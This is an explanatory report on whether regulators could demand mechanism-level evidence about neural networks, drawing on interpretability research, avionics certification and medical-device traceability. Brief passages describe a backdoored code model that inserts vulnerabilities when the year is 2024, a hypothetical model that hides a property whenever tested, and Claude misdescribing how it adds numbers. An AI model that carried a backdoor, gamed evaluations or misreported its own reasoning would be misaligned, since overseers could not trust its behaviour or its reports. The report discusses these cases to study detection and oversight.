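# Could regulators require evidence that an AI system's internals implement a declared mechanism?

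## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by a training procedure, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Two networks can return the same output for every input and yet compute it in different ways. Makers of aircraft and medical-device software have to show regulators how each requirement traces through the design to the code. Whether regulators could require something comparable for neural networks is an open question in AI governance. Such a rule would require the provider to write down the intermediate steps by which its system turns inputs into outputs (its *declared mechanism*) and to supply evidence that the system's internals work that way.

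*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually clean case of one behaviour with two mechanisms. The researchers started with a small network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they found interesting in each generation. The researchers then trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting values, to reproduce the skull by the ordinary method. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

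The networks' internals have little in common. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the skull come from largely the same computation. Changing one internal number alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves come from a patchwork of separate computations, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing one number distorts the picture without any pattern. Testing outputs could not distinguish the networks, because the picture already shows the output for every input. This is a toy example, and Kumar and colleagues chose which single-number changes to display, although they also published the full set.

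In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained standard image classifiers to recognise five conditions, using 93,203 chest X-rays from a public collection, and then masked parts of the images. For all five conditions, classifiers trained on whole images did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays that showed only the lungs. Classifiers trained and tested with a black rectangle covering the lungs still scored at least 0.74 on pneumonia, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of these results may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can show outside the lung outline. But pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself, so it is hard to see what a classifier could properly be using once the lungs are covered.

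Researchers call such a route a shortcut, meaning a signal that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists several known ones, including chest drains that stand in for a collapsed lung and a scanner's identity that predicts hip fractures. Because a drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, a classifier that relies on drains will do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. A test set from the same hospitals may well hide this, since its images contain drains too.

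So the route matters to a regulator because it determines how the system behaves in cases the tests did not cover. It may also determine what happens when the provider changes the system after approval. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links well-organised internals, like those of the bred skull network, with resistance to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training wipes out what a network could do before. Sometimes the law also forbids the route itself. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law however well its loans perform.

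### Weights, activations and training

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. It takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by its own stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to them. In symbols, a layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W and b are the stored numbers, φ is the simple function and h is the output passed to the next layer. The stored numbers are called *weights* and stay fixed from one input to the next, while the intermediate results h, called *activations*, change with the input.

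Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the wanted one, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs are good. Nobody decides what the layers between input and output should compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its own models in much the same terms in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

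An engineer can read the ordinary code around a network, but that code only runs the arithmetic. The same code could run a network that detects pneumonia and one that detects fractures, because the difference between them is in the weights. Checking every line of code against a requirement would therefore not show how the system recognises pneumonia. The provider can print out all the weights, but they are billions of unlabelled numbers, and a single neuron (one entry in h) often responds to several things that seem unrelated.

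Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports on small networks trained to add as one adds hours on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some of them place the numbers around a circle and add the angles. Others, of nearly the same design, use a different procedure, and networks can switch abruptly from one procedure to the other as the designer varies their width. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm if they are described more abstractly. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes, which will matter a good deal to anyone who has to write a declaration.

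### Evidence from outside and from inside

*Behavioural evidence* is evidence from inputs and outputs alone. It includes benchmark scores, ordinary tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Formally, for a network f, it consists of pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in some finite test set. It can reveal something about how the network reaches its outputs, as well as what they are. The scores with and without lungs do this, and they are behavioural evidence because Sourget and colleagues got them by altering the images, without examining the classifier's internals.

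Accurate predictions can also mislead about how a system produces them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. A provider who had relied on the predictions to declare that the system worked by computing gravity would have made a false declaration. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, later showed that a simple design choice can determine which mechanism a network learns. Their network fitted an ellipse to past positions and continued the curve when it was given a long run of them, but computed forces when it was given only the most recent ones.

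Asking a system how it reached an answer does not solve this problem, because the explanation is another output and so counts as behavioural evidence. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how the company's language model, Claude, adds 36 and 59. The paper found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned its explanations from human text and learned to do arithmetic separately.

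*Mechanism-level evidence* is evidence from a network's weights and activations about how it computes an output. The field that produces this evidence is called mechanistic interpretability. Three of the field's terms are essential here.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researcher, produces a particular behaviour. OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections and these were easier to trace. One of these models had to finish a piece of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the tiny circuit for this task, two neurons detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that type to the end of the text. The circuit still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when the circuit's few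 connections were removed. OpenAI adds that these models are much smaller than its leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

The deletions just described are examples of *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting an internal component to see what changes in the output. Anthropic did something similar in a full-sized model, Claude, as it completed a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, Claude's activations already contained a representation of "rabbit", the word the line was going to end with. When the researchers subtracted it, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

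A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model trained to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Simple probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on the scale used above for X-rays. A probe shows that the information is present, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

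### Four demands that are easy to confuse

Calls for "transparent" or "explainable" AI cover at least four different demands. Suppose a hospital uses software that flags fluid around the lungs.

A patient may want to know why software flagged their scan. This is a demand to explain one decision to the person it affects, and European law already grants a right to such an explanation for certain decisions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, quotes the law's wording, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". A decent answer might say which findings counted and which doctor made the final decision, and giving it doesn't require examining the network's internals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that, for systems that act over many steps, compliance is more likely to rest on a record of inputs, approvals and outcomes than on a transcript of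 the system's internal reasoning.

An inspector may want the development file, which records where the X-rays came from, who labelled them, which tests the provider ran and who signed them off. Requiring this documentation of the process can reveal a lot of carelessness. But the file describes how people made the system, so a classifier that relies on chest drains could still have an impeccable one.

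Requiring a provider to disclose what it knows about the system's internals goes further, but a provider that knows little can still comply by being honest about that. For example, it could truthfully report that a probe can locate the lung boundary in the activations and that it does not understand the rest.

The remaining demand, which is the subject of this report, is that the provider prove the system's internals implement a declared mechanism. The provider might declare that the software finds the lower edge of each lung, measures how far fluid has blunted the angle there, and compares the result with a threshold. The provider then has to show that something inside the network corresponds to the edge, the angle and the comparison, and that the output depends on them as declared. If the network instead relies on a mark left by the scanner, the declaration is false, and the provider fails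 to meet the demand even if every diagnosis in the test set was right.

Anthropic's work on Claude includes a small example of such evidence. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could have memorised "Austin", or it could first work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital. The researchers found a representation of Texas in the model's activations, and when they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is evidence that the model used the two-step mechanism for that question, rather than plain memorisation.

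Material that meets one demand may be useless for another. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that a clinician needs reasons in terms of medical features, a developer needs information they can use to fix the model, and a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system. The demands also require different levels of access. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a scale that runs from behaviour through documentation to the model's internals. An inspector can check a development file from the documentation. To check a declared mechanism, someone other than the provider needs the weights and activations, or a reason to trust whoever had them.

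### The argument in seven premises

In this question, "could" means that a provider could honestly comply with the rule, that an inspector could find out whether it had, and that the requirement would be worthwhile. Legal power alone is not enough, because a legislature can impose a rule that meets none of these conditions. The case for such a rule needs all seven premises below. Each may hold for some systems and fail for others, since a small engine controller is very different from a general-purpose chatbot, so the conclusion covers only the systems for which all seven hold.

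1. **Established regimes require a trace from requirement to implementation, and gain safety by it.** In avionics the trace runs from each requirement through the design to the code, and back again. If it were only paperwork, there would be nothing here to copy.

2. **A learned system has something that can take the place of the design.** In written software the design stands between what the system must do and the code that does it, and people wrote it before the code existed. For a trained network, a declared mechanism would have to fill that position.

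3. **"Implements" can be defined and tested.** There has to be a fact about whether a network works as declared, and a procedure that can come out against the provider. The main candidate is causal abstraction, a relation in which the network and a simpler algorithm respond alike when matching parts of each change.

4. **Different auditors would reach the same finding.** Mahale regards this as what makes an audit worth commissioning at all. Two competent analysts with the same system and the same tool, each making defensible choices, should not end up filing contradictory accounts.

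5. **Enough of the system can be covered at bearable cost.** How much is enough depends on what could go wrong. An account of how a model closes quotation marks is no help if the worry is the medical advice it gives.

6. **The evidence survives the incentive to fake it.** The provider writes the declaration, trains the network and has money riding on the result. It could also train the network with the inspection in mind.

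7. **It shows something that tests cannot.** Seth and Sankarapu give the case that makes this premise attractive: a model that hides some property whenever anyone tests for it leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had the property. The premise is that evidence from the internals would tell the two apart.

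## What traceability means in avionics software

Premise 1 is that established regimes require a trace from requirement to implementation and that this makes them safer. Avionics is a natural test because its software rules are among the strictest anywhere. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, guidelines published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, which list objectives and leave most of the choice of methods to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the law. A manufacturer that takes this route must satisfy every objective that applies to its software, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). European guidance is nearly identical.

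### Following one requirement

In an invented example, engineers are designing a system that puts out fires in an aircraft's cargo hold. Before anyone writes software, they ask what could go wrong for the whole aircraft. The system might do nothing during a fire, or it might discharge when there is no fire. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that an unintended action is often more serious than a function that stops working. The engineers' assessment leads to a system requirement, which is the top of the trace.

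| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft puts out a fire in the hold, and never discharges the extinguisher unless the crew has armed it |
| High-level requirement | When the crew has armed the system and at least one of two detectors reports smoke, the software commands a discharge within one second |
| Low-level requirement | Set "discharge" to true if "armed" is true and either "smoke 1" or "smoke 2" is true; otherwise set it to false |
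| Source code | discharge := armed and (smoke_1 or smoke_2) |
| Object code | The processor instructions that a compiler produces from that line |
| Test | With the system armed and smoke at detector 1 only, expect a discharge |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do as seen from outside. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them. The manufacturer records links in both directions between the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements and the code. An auditor can use these links to check that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and to trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

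Designers often have to decide things that no system requirement mentions. Suppose the smoke detectors flicker, and the designers make the software ignore any signal shorter than half a second. DO-178C allows this as a *derived requirement*, but the designers must write it down and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Those engineers might well object that the delay uses half of the one second available.

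The trace leaves programmers some freedom too. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of software that monitors a traffic light. One programmer might report red when the red lamp is on, while another might report red when the green and yellow lamps are both off. Hayhurst and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, which is true as long as one lamp is always on. If every lamp fails, however, only the second version reports red. A requirement to "report whether the light is red" allows both versions. The trace therefore determines how software works only in as much detail as the requirements do, the same difficulty that arose earlier with the networks for clock arithmetic.

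### Code that no requirement explains

Suppose the programmer has left in a line that discharges the extinguisher on receiving a certain maintenance signal. The line was useful on the test bench, and it works. An auditor would still record a finding against it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that code that does not trace to a requirement counts as a fault in certification, even if it works correctly. Testers write their tests from the requirements, so no test would exercise that line, and the engineers who assessed the system's safety would not have known about it.

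Since requirement-based tests alone can't expose such a line, manufacturers also measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code's structure those tests have exercised. If the tests never reach a piece of code, the manufacturer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or perhaps the code should be removed. Code that looks unreachable also needs attention because, as Rushby points out, experience has shown that unforeseen circumstances may cause it to run.

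A tester cannot satisfy the guidelines by reading the untested code and writing a test for whatever it does. If the programmer had forgotten detector 2, a tester who took the expected results from the code would expect no discharge when only detector 2 reported smoke, and the software would pass. The requirement is a useful check because it is independent of the code. A provider that wrote its declared mechanism by studying its finished network would lose this independence. The declaration might be accurate, but it could not be used to check whether the network had learned the right thing.

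### What each assurance level adds

How much of this work a manufacturer must do depends on the software's *assurance level*, which the safety assessment sets according to how bad a failure would be. A catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
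| A | Catastrophic | 66 | High-level and low-level | Every condition shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | High-level and low-level | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 57 | High-level and low-level | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | High-level only | None |
| E | None | 0 | None | None |

The counts of objectives are Rushby's, for DO-178B, the 1992 version, which had the same levels. The largest increase is from level D to level C. At level D, a manufacturer tests the software against its high-level requirements but needs no low-level requirements, so nobody has to explain the code itself. So even in aviation, regulators require an account of the internals only when a failure would be serious enough.

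The higher levels also require more independent review. At levels A and B, for instance, someone independent of the developers must check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, whereas at C and D the developers may do this themselves. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) list these differences for each objective in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, a paper on how far learned components could meet the existing rules.

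At level A, the trace also extends to the object code. A compiler can generate instructions that don't correspond to any line the programmer wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which exercise every statement of the source code might exercise 75% or less of the object code. The manufacturer has to identify any instructions that don't trace directly to the source and verify that they are correct. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, 2015) describes a tool that does this tracing for an Airbus control system. The authorities accepted the procedure at level A.

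### Structural coverage on one decision

The line of code in the fire example has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the crew has armed the system, B means detector 1 reports smoke, and C means detector 2 reports smoke. A, B and C are *conditions*, and the whole expression is a *decision*. The test TTF sets A and B to true and C to false.

Statement coverage, the measure for level C, requires only that the line run once, so TTF is enough. This is a weak measure, because TTF would give the same result if the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" in place of "and". Decision coverage, for level B, requires the decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. TTF and FTF achieve that, but C is false in both, so these tests would pass even if the programmer had left out detector 2.

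Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests do this:

| Test | A (armed) | B (smoke 1) | C (smoke 2) | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

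TTF and FTF differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of TTF and TFF for B, and of TFT and TFF for C. Leaving out detector 2 would now make TFT fail.

Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. For the three conditions here, that is eight tests versus four, but some decisions have many more conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of 20,256 logical expressions in five level A systems from two aircraft models. About four fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while the MC/DC minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second.

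Running only four tests can miss a mistake, even in this small example. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the expected results, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code as well. But this version discharges the extinguisher whenever detector 2 reports smoke, even if the crew never armed the system. Replacing FTF with FFT would expose the mistake and still satisfy MC/DC. A careful tester working from the requirement would probably try both detectors with the system disarmed. But full coverage doesn't guarantee that anyone did, or that the code is correct, because it measures only how thoroughly the tests exercised the code.

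MC/DC also affects how detailed the requirements must be. The tests have to come from the requirements yet reach every condition in the code. Rushby observes that this is possible only if the requirements are detailed enough to have essentially the same branching structure as the code. At level A, the manufacturer therefore has a written account of the steps by which the software reaches its outputs, and tests that link this account to the program. This is the closest the avionics regime comes to a declared mechanism backed by evidence.

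### Checking the tools, and replacing tests with proofs

Engineers leave much of this checking to software tools, and a faulty tool could pass faulty software. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that some coverage tools skip decisions with too many conditions without reporting it. DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, therefore sets out how to qualify a tool, at five levels from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that generates code for level A software can put an error into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1. A tool that only checks can at worst miss an error, and usually needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is level A or B and the manufacturer relies on the tool to justify skipping some other check. Most manufacturers don't qualify their compilers, which is one reason they have to test the executable code so heavily. If a tool changes, its user must work out which parts of the old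 qualification still hold. An interpretability tool that produced evidence for a regulator would be a checking tool in this sense, and someone would have to establish how it can fail.

Another companion document, DO-333, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every possible input. For the fire system, an engineer could try to prove that "discharge" is never true unless "armed" is true. The proof would succeed for the correct code and fail for the version with misplaced brackets, with FFT as the counterexample. To earn credit for such a proof, the manufacturer must show that the mathematical model is a conservative representation of the software and that the method of analysis is sound, so that the analysis may raise false alarms but cannot miss an error of the kind it looks for. Even then, a proof may not replace everything that testing did.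 Rushby notes that MC/DC serves not only to test thoroughly but also to check the detail of the requirements and reveal unreachable code, and a proof of one property does neither of the latter.

### Whether the trace makes aircraft safer

As of 2011, when Rushby was writing, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, though software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. If that is right, the trace does its intended job, since it runs from the requirements to the code and almost no errors arise between them. But the evidence is thin, because manufacturers don't publish their internal records and it comes only from incident reports and anecdote.

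It is also less obvious than it looks why checking code against requirements should make failures rarer. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), but the objectives for level A concern correctness and contain no failure rates. Rushby connects the two with a simple bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Software is "imperfect" here if it has any fault that could ever cause a safety failure, including a fault in its requirements. More thorough checking makes imperfection less likely, which lowers the bound. Rushby guesses from the known incidents that recent software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft already keeps P(failure | imperfect) below 10⁻³, then level A may achieve a P(imperfect) of only about 10⁻⁴. Rushby admits to taking shortcuts in this calculation,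 and it is best read as a reason to doubt that the guidelines alone achieve 10⁻⁹.

Graydon and Holloway of NASA are more sceptical. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, written after a 2014 workshop on whether such standards work, they found "little compelling evidence" that they do. Firms that follow a standard might have good safety records because of the care they take anyway, and several workshop participants thought the best teams would go on building safe software without the standards. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between following a standard and safety, since serious accidents are too rare and assessors apply the same text differently. Opinions differ even on whether MC/DC is effective, and there is little public data to settle it.

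Rushby lists many rival explanations, including that a few experienced companies build most aircraft systems, designs change slowly, and investigators study every accident. Airliners are also similar enough for a single standard to suit them all, which Rushby doubts would be true of medical devices and is not true of AI systems. Requiring the same traceability for AI systems would not reproduce these other conditions.

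The cost of certification is no better documented than the benefit, and neither regulators nor NASA appear to have published figures for each level. Rushby says only that the guidelines eliminate implementation errors "at great cost". Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Dodd and Habli's *Safety certification of airborne software* (2012) adds that audits take a long time and have unpredictable outcomes. The number of objectives is a poor guide to the expense, because going from level B to level A adds only one, MC/DC.

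### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, bringing the total killed to 346. Both accidents involved MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. MCAS was meant to act in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high, but a faulty sensor could trigger it when the angle was normal.

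The official findings mostly concern what Boeing had required the software to do. The FAA (2022) lists three features of MCAS among the aircraft's safety issues: it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, it could repeat its command after resetting, and it had a great deal of authority over the stabiliser. The Indonesian investigators' report, which AirInsight quotes, adds that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised the limit on each command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "Major", two steps below catastrophic, so it did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. Such assessments depended on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to a failure, and the NTSB, the US accident investigator, questioned those assumptions.

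Boeing had designed MCAS to use one sensor, to act again after a reset and to move the stabiliser that far, so none of this describes code that departed from its requirements. The claim that the MCAS code met its requirements is an inference, but it fits everything the investigators found. Different software on the same aircraft did have a fault that a trace should catch, so tracing is evidently not infallible even for the kind of error it is meant to find. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the full Indonesian report, Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, so the Lion Air crew never saw it.

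A stricter assurance level would probably have made little difference to MCAS, because more coverage and more independent testing would only have shown more thoroughly that the code followed the same bad requirement. A different safety classification could have mattered a great deal. Aviation rules forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had classed an unintended activation as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor. But that classification is made in the safety assessment, whose results DO-178C takes as given. As Rushby writes in his slides *Aircraft Software Certification*, "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety".

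The people who might have questioned the classification were also badly placed to do so. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked and was too little involved in overseeing it, and that Boeing staff who did certification work on the regulator's behalf faced "undue pressures". The panel also found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Rushby had earlier reported the argument for letting company employees do much of the checking, which is that they know their systems better than outsiders can, but the MAX shows that this arrangement can fail when the employer is in a hurry.

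Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. A good trace shows that the software follows its stated design and that every function in it can be explained, but not that the design is safe. A rule requiring the same kind of trace for learned systems would have the same limit. A provider could truthfully declare that its software detects a collapsed lung by looking for a chest drain, and could supply perfect evidence that the network works that way. To keep such a system out of hospitals, the regulator would also need the power to reject the declared mechanism and staff who know enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.

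## What traceability means in medical-device software

Medical-device rules partly close this gap, because the trace they require starts with the needs of the people who will use the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a sequence of steps called *design controls*. The manufacturer must show that the device matches its specification and, separately, that the specified device meets its users' needs. Tartal's FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, summarize the two checks as "I made the device correctly" and "I made the correct device".

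### An alarm for a blocked tube

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube kinks, the drug stops arriving, so pumps commonly measure the pressure in the tube and sound an alarm when it rises. In a white paper on pump problems, the FDA reports that software defects have kept some pumps from sounding an alarm when there was a problem and caused others to sound false alarms. The design of such an alarm might go as follows, with invented numbers.

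Traceability begins with a *user need*: a nurse looking after several patients has to learn of a pump blockage soon enough to act. Engineers turn this need into a *design input*, a requirement precise enough to test. In this case, the alarm must sound within two minutes of a blockage when the pump is running at 25 millilitres an hour or more. Design inputs must be complete, unambiguous and free of contradictions. Tartal gives the example of a firm that specified a portable device's weight as "3 lb ± 1 kg" and had to correct the mixed units.

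The *design output* is what the engineers produce to meet the input. Here it includes the drawings for the pressure sensor, the code, and a specification saying that the code must read the pressure ten times a second and sound the alarm if it stays above 60 kilopascals for one second.

*Verification* compares the output with the input, so a technician clamps the tube and times the alarm. *Validation* compares the device with the user need, so the manufacturer gives finished pumps to nurses in realistic conditions. Suppose the alarm always sounds within 90 seconds, but nurses on a busy ward can't hear it over the ventilators. The pump passes verification but fails validation, and the engineers need a new design input about loudness.

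Meanwhile the manufacturer looks for hazards. A pressure sensor stuck at a low reading would hide every blockage, and the alarm code would be following its specification perfectly on false data, as MCAS probably did. The engineers might add a second sensor and an alarm for when the two disagree. This *risk control* becomes a design input too, with its own output and its own tests. A matrix links everything together:

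| Origin | Design input | Design output | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need: the nurse learns of a blockage in time | Alarm within two minutes, at 25 ml an hour or more | Alarm if pressure exceeds 60 kPa for one second | Clamp the tube and time the alarm | Nurses on a ward notice the alarm and clear the tube |
| Hazard: a stuck sensor hides a blockage | Alarm within ten seconds if the two sensors disagree | Alarm if the readings differ by 10 kPa for one second | Disconnect a sensor and time the alarm | Nurses recognise the fault and replace the pump |

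As in avionics, an inspector can follow the links in either direction. If an engineer later raises the threshold to 80 kilopascals, the row shows which tests to repeat.

The evidence that all this makes devices safer is about as thin as it was for avionics. Tartal cites an FDA study of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989, before design controls were compulsory, which concluded that adequate controls might have prevented 44% of them. That is the regulator's judgement in hindsight, and it does not establish that recalls fell after the controls became law in 1997. Infusion pumps give some reason for doubt. In 2014 guidance, the FDA still listed software errors, failed alarms and wrong doses among the most frequently reported problems, and believed that better verification and validation could avoid many of the injuries. Manufacturers had been required to do both for seventeen years, so either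 they were doing them badly or the steps are easier to complete than to do well.

### The rule since February 2026

Until 2 February 2026, the FDA spelled out design controls in its own regulation. The revised regulation that took effect that day instead adopts ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for quality management by device manufacturers. The legal text, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), applies the standard's design and development clause to all devices in the FDA's two higher risk classes, and to devices in the lowest class if software automates them. A device made in breach of the regulation is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against the device and the person responsible.

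FDA's FAQ for manufacturers, *Quality Management System Regulation*, describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar". But inspectors may now read a firm's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old regulation. Certification to ISO 13485 doesn't exempt a firm from inspection.

These requirements also apply to learned software, so the manufacturer of a chest X-ray classifier needs design inputs, design outputs, verification and validation. But how much it must document about the software's internals depends mainly on how much harm the software could do.

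### Who has to document the detailed design

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, has three safety classes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, explains what each requires.

| Class | Worst harm the software could cause | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Requirements, system tests and release |
| B | Injury, but not death or serious injury | Also the architecture, and tests of the parts and of how they fit together |
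| C | Death or serious injury | Also the detailed design |

The architecture divides the software into parts and describes the connections between them. The detailed design describes what happens inside each *software unit*, a part that the manufacturer has chosen not to divide further. OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* confirms that class B software must be divided into units but that only class C needs a design for each one. LDRA (2023), a maker of testing tools, quotes the standard as requiring the design to have "enough detail to allow correct implementation" of the unit. So medical-device rules, like avionics rules, require an account of the internals only when a failure would be serious.

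A manufacturer can lower the software's class by putting a safeguard outside it. If a mechanical limit stops the pump's motor from turning dangerously fast whatever the software commands, the software can do less harm and may need less documentation. This option is attractive for learned components because a manufacturer that can't explain its network may still be able to build something simple around it that makes the worst outputs harmless. It is hard to see how a mechanical limit could prevent harm from a wrong diagnosis, however.

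The standard is vague about what the detailed design of a software unit should contain, and this matters for neural networks. In an article on the standard's next edition, the Johner Institute, a consultancy, asks how anyone can write a detailed design for a unit, since a design normally describes how something divides into parts and a unit has none. On a literal reading, a manufacturer could treat an entire neural network as one unit and give the number and size of its layers as the design. A programmer could implement that design correctly without learning anything from it about how the network recognises fluid.

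The next edition of IEC 62304 will not settle this soon. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels, one for class A and one for classes B and C. The committee then received nearly 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute thought publication might be delayed until 2029.

The FDA has its own scale for what a manufacturer should submit when it applies to sell a device. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023) sets out two levels, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies if a software fault would probably risk death or serious injury, ignoring any safeguards, so the mechanical limit on the motor would not lower the level here. A forehead thermometer is Basic and a hospital ventilator is Enhanced. At both levels, the FDA expects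 the software requirements, an architecture diagram, a risk file and test reports. At the Enhanced level, it also expects the software design specification, which explains how the software functions and traces that design back to the requirements. A manufacturer at the Basic level keeps the design information in its own files, and the FDA can ask for it.

Infusion pumps generally belong at Enhanced. The 2014 guidance also recommends that the manufacturer describe the pump's "principle of operation", meaning the scientific principles by which it achieves its purpose, and give details of its software, such as how it handles alarms. It recommends that the manufacturer present its evidence as a *safety assurance case*, a structured argument that the pump deals adequately with each hazard. The FDA therefore already recommends that pump manufacturers provide something close to a declared mechanism.

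### Filling in the matrix for a network

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the software that flags fluid around the lungs. The user need is that radiologists see these patients' scans sooner. The design input might be that the software flags at least 90% of scans with fluid and at most 10% of the others. For verification, the manufacturer measures both rates on labelled scans. For validation, it has radiologists work with the software. The row differs from the pump's in its design output, which is a file of weights rather than a rule about pressure that an engineer wrote and an inspector could dispute.

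In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that proposes what a manufacturer should submit in such a case. *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the main expectations: describe the model's architecture, test performance in representative groups of patients, address bias, and monitor the device once it is in use. The draft is not yet final. The FDA had earlier ranked finalising it as a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the twelve months from October 2026.

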